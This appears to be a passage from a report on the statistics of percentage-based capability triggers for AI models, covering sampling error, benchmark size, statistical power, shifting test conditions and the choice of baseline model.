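A percentage rule depends on the ratio of two scores, which in the made-up case is 55/50, or 1.10. Let q and p be the true averages of the new and old models, and let e and d be the sampling errors in their scores. The measured ratio is (q + e)/(p + d). If the errors are small compared with the scores, this is approximately (q/p)(1 + e/q − d/p). Each error counts as a fraction of its own score. Without pairing, the squares of these fractional errors add up:

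SE of ratio ≈ (q/p) × √((SE₁/q)² + (SE₂/p)²)

Here SE₁ belongs to the new model and SE₂ to the old one. If the models are equally capable, q equals p and the formula simplifies to √(2(1 − p)/(np)). On 200 questions, with no pairing and no true change, it gives these values:

| True score of both models | Standard error of the difference | Standard error of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2 points | 0.44 |
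| 20% | 4.0 points | 0.20 |
| 50% | 5.0 points | 0.10 |
| 80% | 4.0 points | 0.05 |
| 90% | 3.0 points | 0.03 |

The difference in points is most uncertain in the middle of the scale, but the ratio is most uncertain at low scores, because dividing by a small score magnifies the error. At a baseline of 5%, chance alone typically moves the ratio by 44%, more than four times the rise that a 10% rule requires. At 90%, it moves the ratio by about 3%. This makes a rule harder to write, because low scores are also where percentage rises are most meaningful.

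Pairing reduces the standard error of the ratio by the same proportion at every baseline. If the models' marks have a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is 29%. The standard error is then 0.07 at a baseline of 50% but 0.31 at 5%, so the ratio is still very uncertain for a weak model.

The approximation is also poor at the bottom of the scale. If two models both have a true score of 5%, each gets ten of the 200 questions right on average. When the new model gets ten right, the score appears to double if the old model got five, but to fall by only a third if the old model got 15. Luck can therefore produce a large apparent rise more easily than an equally large fall. When both models get ten right, the simple formula gives a 95% interval for the ratio of 0.15 to 1.85. Calculating the interval from the logarithm of the ratio, which allows for the asymmetry, gives 0.43 to 2.35.

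### Benchmarks with few questions

All these intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well this works on small samples. Specialised benchmarks are often small because good questions are expensive. FrontierMath had about 300 problems in 23 categories, and some categories had fewer than three problems.

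Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests by drawing 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should have. Intervals from the bootstrap, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the results, also missed it too often on small tests.

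The usual formula fails most visibly near the ends of the scale. If a model gets all 20 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the model's true accuracy were certainly 100%. If it gets one of 20 right, the interval runs from −5% to 15%. For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which can't go below 0% or above 100%, or a Bayesian interval that treats every accuracy as equally likely before the test. For 20 right answers out of 20, both have a lower limit of about 84%. For one out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 1% to 24%.

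Claude Mythos Preview completed two of Anthropic's three longest AI research tasks. If those tasks are a fair sample of such work, the Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 21% to 94%. A later model that completed all three would score 50% higher, but this would be almost no evidence that it is better. With a larger sample, such as 100 right answers out of 200, the Wilson interval and the usual one agree to within a tenth of a percentage point.

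Comparing two models on a small test is even harder. In the simulations, the usual intervals for a difference were too narrow, whether or not the results were paired, and clustered standard errors did not fix this when questions were related. The Bayesian methods did well in every case. For two models tested separately, evaluators draw thousands of plausible accuracies for each model, given its results, and compare the draws. Bowyer and colleagues did this for differences and for odds, but evaluators could just as easily divide one model's draws by the other's to get an interval for a percentage rise.

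The main simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian methods, because they generate data from the same assumptions those methods make. When Bowyer and colleagues changed the true accuracies to break these assumptions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small tests, but they generally still contained the true value at least as often as the usual intervals. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual methods work for tests with thousands of questions, but decline to say how many questions are enough to use them safely.

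### Whether a fixed benchmark is a sample

The benchmark's makers wrote or selected the 200 questions rather than drawing them at random from a pool, and every model takes the same ones. One could therefore say that the choice of questions adds no error. *CleanScore* (2026), which presents a method for auditing benchmarks, uses this convention. It estimates the average over the benchmark's own items, so an audit of every item has no item-sampling error.

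In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on these particular questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions like them. If the model's chances of success are spread evenly, as in Miller's example, and it answers each of 200 questions ten times, the standard error is 0.9 points for benchmark accuracy and 2.2 points for generalized accuracy. With more answers per question, the error in benchmark accuracy would shrink towards zero, but the error in generalized accuracy would never fall below 2.0 points.

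Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks. Some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work. The usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that estimates each AI system's ability and each question's difficulty. This model gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

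Most writers want to generalize beyond the specific questions in a benchmark. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, says that "we almost never care about those particular items". Wang allows exceptions, such as a driving theory test with public questions, where the aim is to learn exactly those questions. Another exception is a famous open problem, because nobody would object to a sample size of one if a model solved it.

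A 10% rule fires based on scores on a fixed benchmark, but whether it should fire depends on generalized accuracy. A company worried about cyberattacks, for example, cares about the systems that attackers might target, and 200 test questions are only a proxy for those systems. It should therefore include question variance in the standard error, unless the test tasks are themselves the harmful acts it fears. The standard error still doesn't account for anything the benchmark's makers didn't think to include.

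### How far developers report error bars

When Miller wrote in 2024, developers usually printed the highest score in bold without error bars. He named Meta's Llama 3 report as a notable exception, though its confidence intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow because they treated related questions as independent.

Reporting of sampling error is still inconsistent. Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* describes a review of 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences, only 16% of which used statistical tests in their comparisons. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) covers studies of AI in hiring, where 21 of 28 reports of results gave single figures with no measure of variability. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, calls adoption of the available methods uneven. These reviews mostly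 concern academic work, so they are only indirect evidence of what large developers do.

Developers already have the tools to report sampling error. *evalci* (2026) presents a free Python library that calculates confidence intervals and runs significance tests from a table of scores on each question. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) describes software for very large evaluations that uses Wilson intervals for accuracy.

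Some evaluators report error bars that cover only part of the error. METR's intervals for time horizons account for the choice of tasks, but Wang points out that the intervals for Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, are based only on the variation between runs. In Miller's example with 200 questions and five answers to each, that method would give a standard error of 1.3 points instead of the full 2.4.

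Developers also leave out details that others would need to calculate the error themselves. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined about 50,000 published combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic piece of information needed to reproduce the result. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark where both the developer and an outside evaluator had published results, the outside evaluators had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and the developers 0.0%. These fields describe how the test was run, not its error bars. But a reader who doesn't know how many times the model answered each question can't tell whether a score of 50% on 200 questions has a standard error of 3.5 points or closer to 2.

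Miller recommends that reports comparing models include the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores. Without these or the scores on each question, outsiders have to use the unpaired formula and may be unable to tell a real improvement from chance, even when it is clear from the company's own data.

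## How often a percentage rule fires wrongly or stays silent

If two models are equally capable, the 10% rule in the made-up case fires only when sampling error lifts the measured ratio of their scores to at least 1.10. With 200 separate questions for each model and a true score of 50%, the standard error of the ratio is 0.10. On a bell curve, 16% of comparisons land at least one standard error too high and produce a false alarm. At a true score of 5%, the standard error is 0.44 and the false-alarm rate is 41%. At 90%, the standard error is 0.03 and the false-alarm rate is 0.1%.

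The table compares these rates with exact rates, calculated by summing over every pair of scores the two models could get. It also shows how often the rule misses a real improvement that multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.5, which is roughly the same gain in ability at every baseline.

| Old model's true score | False alarms, bell curve | False alarms, exact | New true score if odds rise by half | Misses of that gain |
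|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 41% | 43% | 7.3% | 23% |
| 10% | 37% | 38% | 14.3% | 17% |
| 20% | 31% | 32% | 27.3% | 12% |
| 50% | 16% | 17% | 60% | 17% |
| 80% | 2% | 3% | 85.7% | 72% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 93.1% | 98% |

The exact rates are slightly higher, mainly because an unlucky result for the old model also lowers the score the new one has to reach. At a 5% baseline, the rule is little better than chance. The old model averages ten right answers, and whenever it gets ten or fewer, which happens 58% of the time, the new model triggers the rule by getting just one more right.

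Pairing helps most in the middle of the scale. With a correlation of 0.5 between the models' marks, the false-alarm rate at a 50% baseline falls from 16% to 8%. At a 5% baseline, it falls only from 41% to 37%.

### Reruns of an unchanged system

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary when nothing changes. They ran coding agents (models with software that lets them use tools) ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One agent's score ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. Another's ranged from 21.4% to 26.4% at its usual temperature, and from 19.8% to 25.2% at a temperature of zero, which in theory should give the same answers every time. In relative terms, the best run beat the worst by 12.5%, 23% and 27%, so a 10% rule could have fired in all three cases.

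Comparing the extremes exaggerates the problem, since a company would normally have one run of each model. With the standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues report, two runs chosen at random would trigger the rule about 1%, 11% and 19% of the time. For an agent that averaged 63.5%, the rule would almost never fire. But these rates reflect only the randomness in the agents' answers, because the tasks stayed the same.

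Averaging more runs reduces this randomness. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point improvement takes nine runs per agent and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. These figures assume an 80% chance of detection and a 5% false-alarm rate.

### Missed improvements

If a model's true score rises from 50% to 55%, exactly the 10% relative increase set by the rule, the rule fires only about half the time, whether the test has 200 questions or 20,000. Sampling error is as likely to put the measured increase below 10% as above it.

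A rule with a 10% threshold catches larger gains more often, but only gains well above 10% trigger it reliably. On a 200-question test without pairing, the rule misses a true improvement from 50% to 58% about 28% of the time. To have an 80% chance of triggering the rule, the new model's true score has to be about 59%, a relative rise of 19%, and a 95% chance requires about 63.5%, a rise of 27%. A company that wants to catch nearly every 10% improvement therefore needs a threshold below 10%.

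The rule also misses gains near the top of the scale, where even a large drop in errors is a small relative rise in score. A rise from 90% to 95% halves the errors but increases the score by only 5.6%. The rule misses this gain about 94% of the time by the bell-curve approximation and 92% by the exact calculation. More precise measurement raises the miss rate, because the rule fires here only when measurement error inflates the gain. Pairing with a correlation of 0.5 raises the miss rate to about 97%, and unlimited testing would raise it to 100%.

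One of Anthropic's recent cyber tests measures whether a model can turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits, with five attempts at each of 50 kinds of crash. Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 245, so failures fell from 29 to five. The score rose by 10.9%, just enough to fire a 10% rule. If Mythos 5.1 had succeeded two fewer times, the rule would not have fired, even though failures would still have fallen by more than three quarters.

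### How many questions a comparison needs

To work out in advance how long a test has to be, a company chooses a false-alarm rate α, the smallest gain δ it wants to detect, and a miss rate β for that gain. The power of the test is 1 − β.

Suppose the rule fires when the measured difference between the scores exceeds a cut-off c:

- If nothing has changed, the false-alarm rate is α when c = z_α × SE. Here SE is the standard error of the difference, and z_α is the number of standard errors that chance exceeds with probability α.
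- If the true gain is δ, the miss rate is β when c = δ − z_β × SE.

Both hold at once when δ = (z_α + z_β) × SE. The standard error is √(V/n), where V is the variance of the difference on a single question, so the number of questions is:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × V / δ²

For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.842, and the square of their sum is 6.18. At scores near 50%, each model contributes a variance of 0.25, so V is 0.5 without pairing. Detecting a gain of five points takes 6.18 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,240 questions. With a correlation of 0.5 between paired marks, which matches Wang's rule of thumb for paired errors, V halves and about 620 questions are enough.

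These figures are one-sided. Only apparent rises count as false alarms, because a fall in the score doesn't fire the trigger. Many published calculations are two-sided and need about 27% more questions, which brings the total in the unpaired case to 1,570.

The rule must also use the cut-off from the calculation. With 1,240 unpaired questions, the cut-off is 3.3 points, or a 6.6% rise from a 50% baseline. If the company uses the longer test but keeps its threshold at 10%, false alarms drop below 1%, but the rule still misses a true five-point gain half the time. The extra questions make the rule more likely to detect the gain that matters only if the threshold is below that gain.

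Miller uses a two-sided version of the formula to estimate that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, and concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. With the variance corrected, the estimate in his example falls to 727. But the example assumes the models' answers involve no randomness. If each model's chance of success is spread evenly across the questions, as in his example of resampling, and it answers each question once, the number rises to about 3,600. With ten answers per question, it falls to about 1,020.

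The formula also requires a guess about how similar the two models' results will be. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of video question-answering methods, gives the smallest difference that a paired test detects with 80% power as about 2.8 × √(d/n), where d is the share of the n questions on which the two systems disagree. For 200 questions, that difference is 9.9 points if the systems disagree on a quarter of them and 4.4 points if they disagree on 5%. In the audit, a 3.0-point gain from one method was better evidence than a 3.5-point gain from another on the same number of questions, because the first method changed fewer answers. A company could estimate d from earlier pairs of its own models.

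### The sizes of dangerous-capability tests

Most tests of dangerous capabilities have far fewer than 620 questions. The table lists some of these tests from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The last column shows the formula's result for a paired comparison from a 50% baseline, assuming a correlation of 0.5 and unrelated questions.

| Test | Number of items | Smallest gain detected with 80% power |
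|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym (turning known software flaws into attacks) | 869 | 4 points |
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 7 points |
| SRE-Bench (reverse-engineering software) | 262 | 8 points |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in laboratory procedures) | 156 | 10 points |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published procedures) | 108 | 12 points |
| Tacit knowledge about making biological weapons | 60 | 16 points |

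Only ExploitGym is long enough to detect a five-point gain reliably. The figures are optimistic for some of the other tests because their items are related. SRE-Bench's 262 items come from 19 programs, and TroubleshootingBench has three questions on each of 52 procedures.

Smaller tests are common in other areas of safety too. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents handle authorization, has 45 items in each comparison. The smallest difference it can detect with 80% power is about 18.5 points if two systems get different results on ten items, and 42.4 points if their results differ on all 45.

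Small tests can still be enough, because some real jumps are very large. On OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, which has 22 hacking challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol solved one and GPT-6 Astra solved ten. A 10% rule would have correctly fired. Even if Sol's one success was on a challenge that Astra failed, two equally capable models would produce a split of ten to one or better in the new model's favour only 0.6% of the time.

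On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten longer attacks, Astra solved nine at least once and Sol solved six. That 50% rise would also trigger the rule, but it is weak evidence by itself. Even if Astra solved the same six as Sol plus three more, all three differences would favour Astra one time in eight if the models were equally capable. The average success rate over repeated attempts is more informative, and it rose from 27% to 59%.

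A large test can still produce frequent false alarms if successes are rare. Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test has roughly 830 starting points for finding and exploiting flaws in open-source software. Claude Mythos 5 achieved the top grade on 13 and Mythos 5.1 on 17, a rise of 31%. With a baseline of 13 successes, a 10% rule would fire about 40% of the time if the models were equally capable and their results independent. That is about as often as on a 200-question test where the old model averages ten right answers. Anthropic describes the rise as a step up in capability, and it may be one.

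### A power study of red-team suites

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated the statistical power of eight suites that developers use as evidence of safety. Most consist of prompts designed to draw harmful output from a model. For each suite, Kaur simulated 8,000 comparisons between an old model that responds harmfully to 1% of prompts and a new one that responds harmfully to 0.5%, to see how often the suite would detect the difference.

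No suite reached 80% power. Power ranged from 15% for XSTest (250 prompts) to 59% for a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited suites, has 520 prompts and 23% power. Reaching 80% would take about 3,680 prompts per model, which matches the formula above. If the prompts came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the required number would nearly double.

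The study measures harm rates, which a developer can halve by training a model to refuse more often, without changing what the model can do. The suites also differ in what they measure. XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. The 1% harm rate is an assumption, and at 8%, half the suites would have enough power to detect a halving. But the same arithmetic applies to any rare event. If an attack succeeds in 0.5% of attempts with the old model's help and 1% with the new one's, detecting that doubling also takes about 3,680 attempts per model.

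Comparing two low rates takes much more data than ruling out a high one. Kaur calculates that if a model's true harm rate is 1%, 299 prompts are enough to give a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful output. A test suite can therefore be large enough to show that a model's harm rate is probably below 1%, but much too small to show that the rate is half the previous model's.

### One percentage for every benchmark

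A company that applies the same percentage threshold to all its benchmarks gets a different false-alarm rate on each. It could keep the rate the same by setting a separate threshold for each benchmark. On an unpaired 200-question test, a 5% false-alarm rate requires a threshold of about 120% when the baseline score is 5%, 18% when it is 50%, and 6% when it is 90%. This would stop the frequent false alarms on hard benchmarks, but at the 5% baseline the rule would miss a true doubling of the score more than half the time. No threshold works well at that baseline, so the company needs a longer or easier test.

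Expressing the threshold in odds solves only part of the problem. If the company used the odds factor from the made-up case, 1.22, on every unpaired 200-question test, the rule would fire in about 33% of comparisons between equally capable models at a 5% baseline, 16% at 50% and 27% at 90%. These false-alarm rates are closer together than those of the 10% rule. At a 90% baseline, the odds rule would also miss the gain in the first table about 29% of the time instead of 98%, but its false-alarm rate there would be high. On either scale, the company has to calculate the threshold separately for each benchmark, from the baseline score, the number of questions and how often the models disagree.

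## The baseline model and the test conditions

Even a carefully calculated threshold works only if both models take the same test in the same way. Months usually pass between the two scores, and the company may change the test conditions, which include everything around the model in a test. For example, it may rewrite the prompt, repair the grader, move to other hardware or let models generate more text. If the new conditions alone would raise the old model's score from 50% to 55%, the 10% rule in the made-up case fires even when the new model is no better than the old one.

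Error bars calculated over the questions don't include the effect of changing the test conditions. They show how much a score would vary with different questions or different answers under the same conditions. If a faulty grader rejects a tenth of all right answers, it does so on any sample of questions, so the score is too low however narrow the error bars are. Fixing the grader raises every score by 11% in relative terms.

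### Prompts and the marking of answers

In the best-known early result, Sclar and colleagues (2023) found that small changes in prompt formatting moved the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). Larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and training to follow instructions did not remove this sensitivity.

Much of this sensitivity may come from the marking. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that differed in their wording and in how they asked for the answer. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, they first used an older marking method that compares the probabilities a model gives to the options. Google's Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language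 model read the written answers and compared them with the key, Gemma-2's standard deviation fell to 0.5 points, and none of the seven models had one above 2 points. Using a different grading model changed no model's average by more than 0.8 points.

Hua and colleagues also asked people to mark a sample of the answers, and for 73% of the questions the verdict was the same under all 12 templates. So the wording changes some individual answers, but most of the changes cancel out in the average.

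More recent models are still sensitive to some changes. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers. On average, the most harmful change to words or spacing, such as typos, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3 points. A company would probably see smaller drops in a normal comparison, because these figures describe the worst of several changes, each tested once, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. A company is also more likely to reword its instructions than to add typos to its questions. However, the models that Hua and colleagues tested were small or are now old, so their reassuring results may not apply to today's best models either.

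Marking errors can affect thousands of scores at once. In February 2025, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, rescored 3,751 submissions to its public leaderboard because the marking software had rejected correct mathematical answers written in an unexpected format. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, the average score on the affected test rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. Anyone who compared a corrected score with an uncorrected one would have mistaken the effect of the correction for progress in capability.

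### Tools, hardware and budgets

Test conditions can matter even more when models use tools. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reports that taking tools away from OpenAI's o4-mini lowered its score on MatSciBench, a materials science test, from 74% to 38%. If a company tested an old model without tools and an equally capable new one with them, it could measure a relative rise of 95%.

Agents also run programs while they work, so their scores depend on the computers they use. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for computing resources. Under the strictest setting, the system shut down a task as soon as it exceeded its specified resources, and 5.8% of tasks failed for technical reasons. With no limit, 0.5% failed for technical reasons, and the model's score was 6 points higher.

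Increasing resources to about three times the specified amount mainly prevented crashes and had no clear effect on the score. Beyond that, the test became easier because the model could use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources, five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.5 points. Anthropic's staff also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, but did not measure by how much. The company recommends scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched, and notes that this variation adds to sampling error.

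Time limits can have larger effects. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, ran GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with two harnesses. It scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard harness. Allowing up to 32 times as long closed most of the gap, so Terminus-2 had mainly slowed the model down. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), removing the time and memory limits raised scores on Terminal-Bench 2 by 5 to 10 points, mostly because of a handful of tasks that kept running out of time.

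Evaluators also limit tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports tests of six models with much higher limits than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million increased the average score by 11.9 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder programming benchmark, nearly doubling an already high limit added only 0.3 points.

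Scores rose by between 6 and 17 points on all five benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues let models submit again after their first answer and counted the best result. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when models were told whether each answer was correct and 9 points when they were not.

### Why more questions do not help

Suppose the conditions of each test shift the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. A shift of this size is plausible for agent tests with unmatched hardware, time limits or harnesses, but probably too high for a multiple-choice test with a good grader. Suppose two models both have a true score of 50%, and a trigger fires when the score rises by 5 points.

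With 1,240 separate questions for each model, sampling error alone gives the difference a standard error of 2.0 points. Five points is 2.5 times that, so the false-alarm rate is 0.6%. Two independent shifts of 3 points give the difference an additional error of √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points. The combined standard error is √(2.0² + 4.2²), or 4.7 points, and the false-alarm rate rises to 14%.

| Questions per model | False alarms, same conditions | False alarms, shifting conditions |
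|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 22% |
| 1,240 | 0.6% | 14% |
| 12,400 | Almost none | 12% |
| Unlimited | None | 12% |

Using ten times as many questions reduces the false-alarm rate only from 14% to 12%, because the same shift affects every question in a test. Even with unlimited questions, a company that accepts a 5% false-alarm rate would need a threshold of 7.0 points. The smallest gain it could then detect with 80% power would be 10.6 points.

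Testing each model under several set-ups and averaging the results works better. With four independently chosen set-ups, the standard deviation of the shift halves to 1.5 points, and the false-alarm rate of the 5-point rule with 1,240 questions drops from 14% to about 4%.

### When shared conditions cancel out

The obvious remedy is to test both models under the same conditions, but the choice of conditions can still change the size of the jump. A clearer prompt might raise scores of 50% and 55% to 55% and 60%. The new model still leads by 5 points, but its relative rise falls from 10% to 9.1%, so the 10% rule no longer fires. If a grader instead rejects a tenth of each model's right answers, the original scores fall to 45% and 49.5%. The relative rise is still 10%, but the gap shrinks to 4.5 points.

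Test conditions usually shift two models' scores by similar but not identical amounts. If the shifts each have a standard deviation of σ and their correlation is c, they add 2σ²(1 − c) to the variance of the difference between the scores. With σ at 3 points and 1,240 questions, the false-alarm rate of the 5-point rule is 14% when c is 0, 8% when c is 0.5 and 2% when c is 0.9.

Several of the experiments give reason to doubt that c is always high. When Romanou and colleagues paraphrased questions, GPT-5 lost up to 5.7 points on average and Claude Opus 4.5 up to 0.4. Rewording the questions could therefore change the gap between the two models by about 5 points, even if both received identical text. A single alteration of the questions changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 20 models on 39 tasks, in which Mizrahi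 and colleagues (2024) also found that paraphrases change rankings.

Identical hardware can also favour one model over another. One Terminal-Bench task requires a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. According to Anthropic, some models start by installing a standard set of data software, which uses up the memory under tight limits before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory. Both approaches work when memory is plentiful, but tight limits favour the second.

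Faulty tasks can lower the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, many of them tests that rejected valid solutions, and retested 19 agents after repairs. Scores changed by up to 12 points. The largest gain that Terminal-Bench (2026) reported was for Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness, while the two weakest agents scored lower than before. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so weak agents rarely solved them even after the repairs. The flawed version made the gap between strong and weak agents look too small, and a company that based a trigger on its scores could have missed a real improvement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are also broken.

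Equal token budgets have a similar limitation. Newer models usually make better use of large budgets, so a budget that is too small can hide part of their improvement. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing model generations at matched budgets over a wide range.

The effects of shared test conditions probably cancel best between two similar versions of one developer's model. They are less likely to cancel when the new model works differently, for instance by writing and running much more code, and such models are among those it is most important for a safety trigger to catch.

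### Retesting the old model

To test both models under the same conditions, the company often has to rerun the old one. Anthropic did this for its system card on Claude Mythos Preview. Staff found a bug that limited models to 200,000 tokens of context, the text a model can take into account at once, even if they could handle a million. They reran the affected research tasks for Claude Opus 4.6 and published the updated scores. Without the rerun, some of the new model's apparent improvement could have come from the bug fix. Anthropic stated that the new scores did not change its earlier safety decisions.

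The company also found that its grader had marked some successful Cybench solutions as wrong, so the older models' scores in the system card may differ from those it published earlier. If it had corrected only the new model's results, the jump would have looked too large.

The remaining difference was that Mythos Preview made 10 attempts at each Cybench challenge and the older models made 30. This does not bias the comparison, because the score is the average success rate, and extra attempts only make the older models' scores more precise. The older models would have had an advantage if Anthropic had counted every challenge that a model solved at least once. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would solve a challenge at least once 40% of the time with 10 attempts and 79% of the time with 30.

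Another result in the system card depends on the scaffold, the software and instructions that guide a model through a task. On a task that involves speeding up a piece of low-level code, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Mythos Preview achieved 399-fold with the standard scaffold, which is 2.1 times Opus 4.6's result with the same scaffold but 6% below its best result. The same-scaffold comparison is the right one for measuring how much the model improved. But a company that wants to know whether anyone can now do more than before needs the best result for both models, and Anthropic's table has no result for Mythos Preview with the experimental scaffold.

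Studies with human participants are harder to repeat. In Anthropic's virology trial, participants wrote laboratory protocols with a model's help. Everyone had 16 hours to work, but the group using Opus 4.5 could spread them over four days, while the groups using Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had three. The average protocol had 5.6 critical failures with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Anthropic warns that some of the differences may come from the trial conditions. Repeating the Opus 4.5 trial would have meant recruiting another group of participants.

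The maintainers of Terminal-Bench now use version numbers to indicate when old results remain valid:

- If the first number changes, the tasks or the agent's working conditions have changed, and evaluators need to run the models again.
- If the second number changes, only the grader has changed, so evaluators can regrade the saved results.
- If the third number changes, as after a correction to the documentation, the old scores still hold.

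A company could apply the same rules to its baseline if it keeps the old model's answers. But a benchmark's tasks can change even when its version number doesn't. Buchanan and colleagues found that 12 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 had changed after release because they relied on outside software or websites. A new model could fail such a task after an equally capable old one had passed it.

Both scores also have to cover the same tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for o3 and o4-mini because of technical difficulties. A score of 70% on those 477 could correspond to anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set. Removing easy questions also changes the result, even when the company removes them for both models. In the made-up case, dropping 20 questions that both models answer correctly leaves 80 and 90 right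 answers out of 180, so the 10% rise becomes 12.5%.

### Small gains that add up

A rule that fires when a model scores at least 10% higher than its predecessor can miss a run of small gains. If the scores are exact, four successive gains of 8% compound to 36% (1.08⁴ − 1) without triggering the rule.

With a 200-question test and no pairing, each 8% gain would have about a 40% chance of triggering the rule, so the rule would probably fire at least once in the four releases, but only by chance. As the company improves its test, the rule becomes more likely to not fire at any of them.

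The table compares four possible baselines. The first model scores 50% and has had a full assessment. The later models include the four with 8% gains and a smaller, cheaper one that scores 52%. All the scores are exact, and every model that sets off the trigger gets a full assessment.

| New model's score | Rise over previous model | Rise over best so far | Rise over last fully assessed | Rise over fixed baseline |
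|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54.0% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 58.3% | 8% | 8% | 17%, fires | 17%, fires |
| 52.0% (smaller model) | −11% | −11% | −11% | 4% |
| 63.0% | 21%, fires | 8% | 8% | 26%, fires |
| 68.0% | 8% | 8% | 17%, fires | 36%, fires |

If the baseline is the previous model, the rule fires once, and only because the smaller model's low score had lowered the baseline. Using the best model so far prevents that kind of false alarm, but each new record then resets the baseline, so the rule never fires and the company's best score would rise from 50% to 68% without a new assessment.

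A fixed baseline captures all the progress made since it was set. But once models have passed the threshold, nearly every later model sets off the trigger, including those that barely differ from one the company has just assessed. An old baseline also becomes harder to use as scores approach the benchmarks' maximum and test conditions change.

The last fully assessed model is the best baseline in most cases. The company has already examined that model's risks, so the trigger only needs to measure how far a new model has moved beyond it. The baseline resets only after another full assessment, so small gains add up until they trigger one. If the last assessed model was weak, the company can instead use the strongest model it has fully assessed. Anthropic did something close to this when it compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6.

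### Baselines that were lucky

The model with the highest score on a benchmark is probably good, but it was probably also lucky. Suppose five models all have a true score of 50% and each takes a separate 200-question test. The highest of the five scores will average about 54%. If the company uses that score as the baseline, a new model must score about 59.5%, instead of 55%, to trigger the 10% rule. The rule then misses a true improvement from 50% to 58% nearly two thirds of the time, compared with 28% when the baseline is the score of one model chosen in advance.

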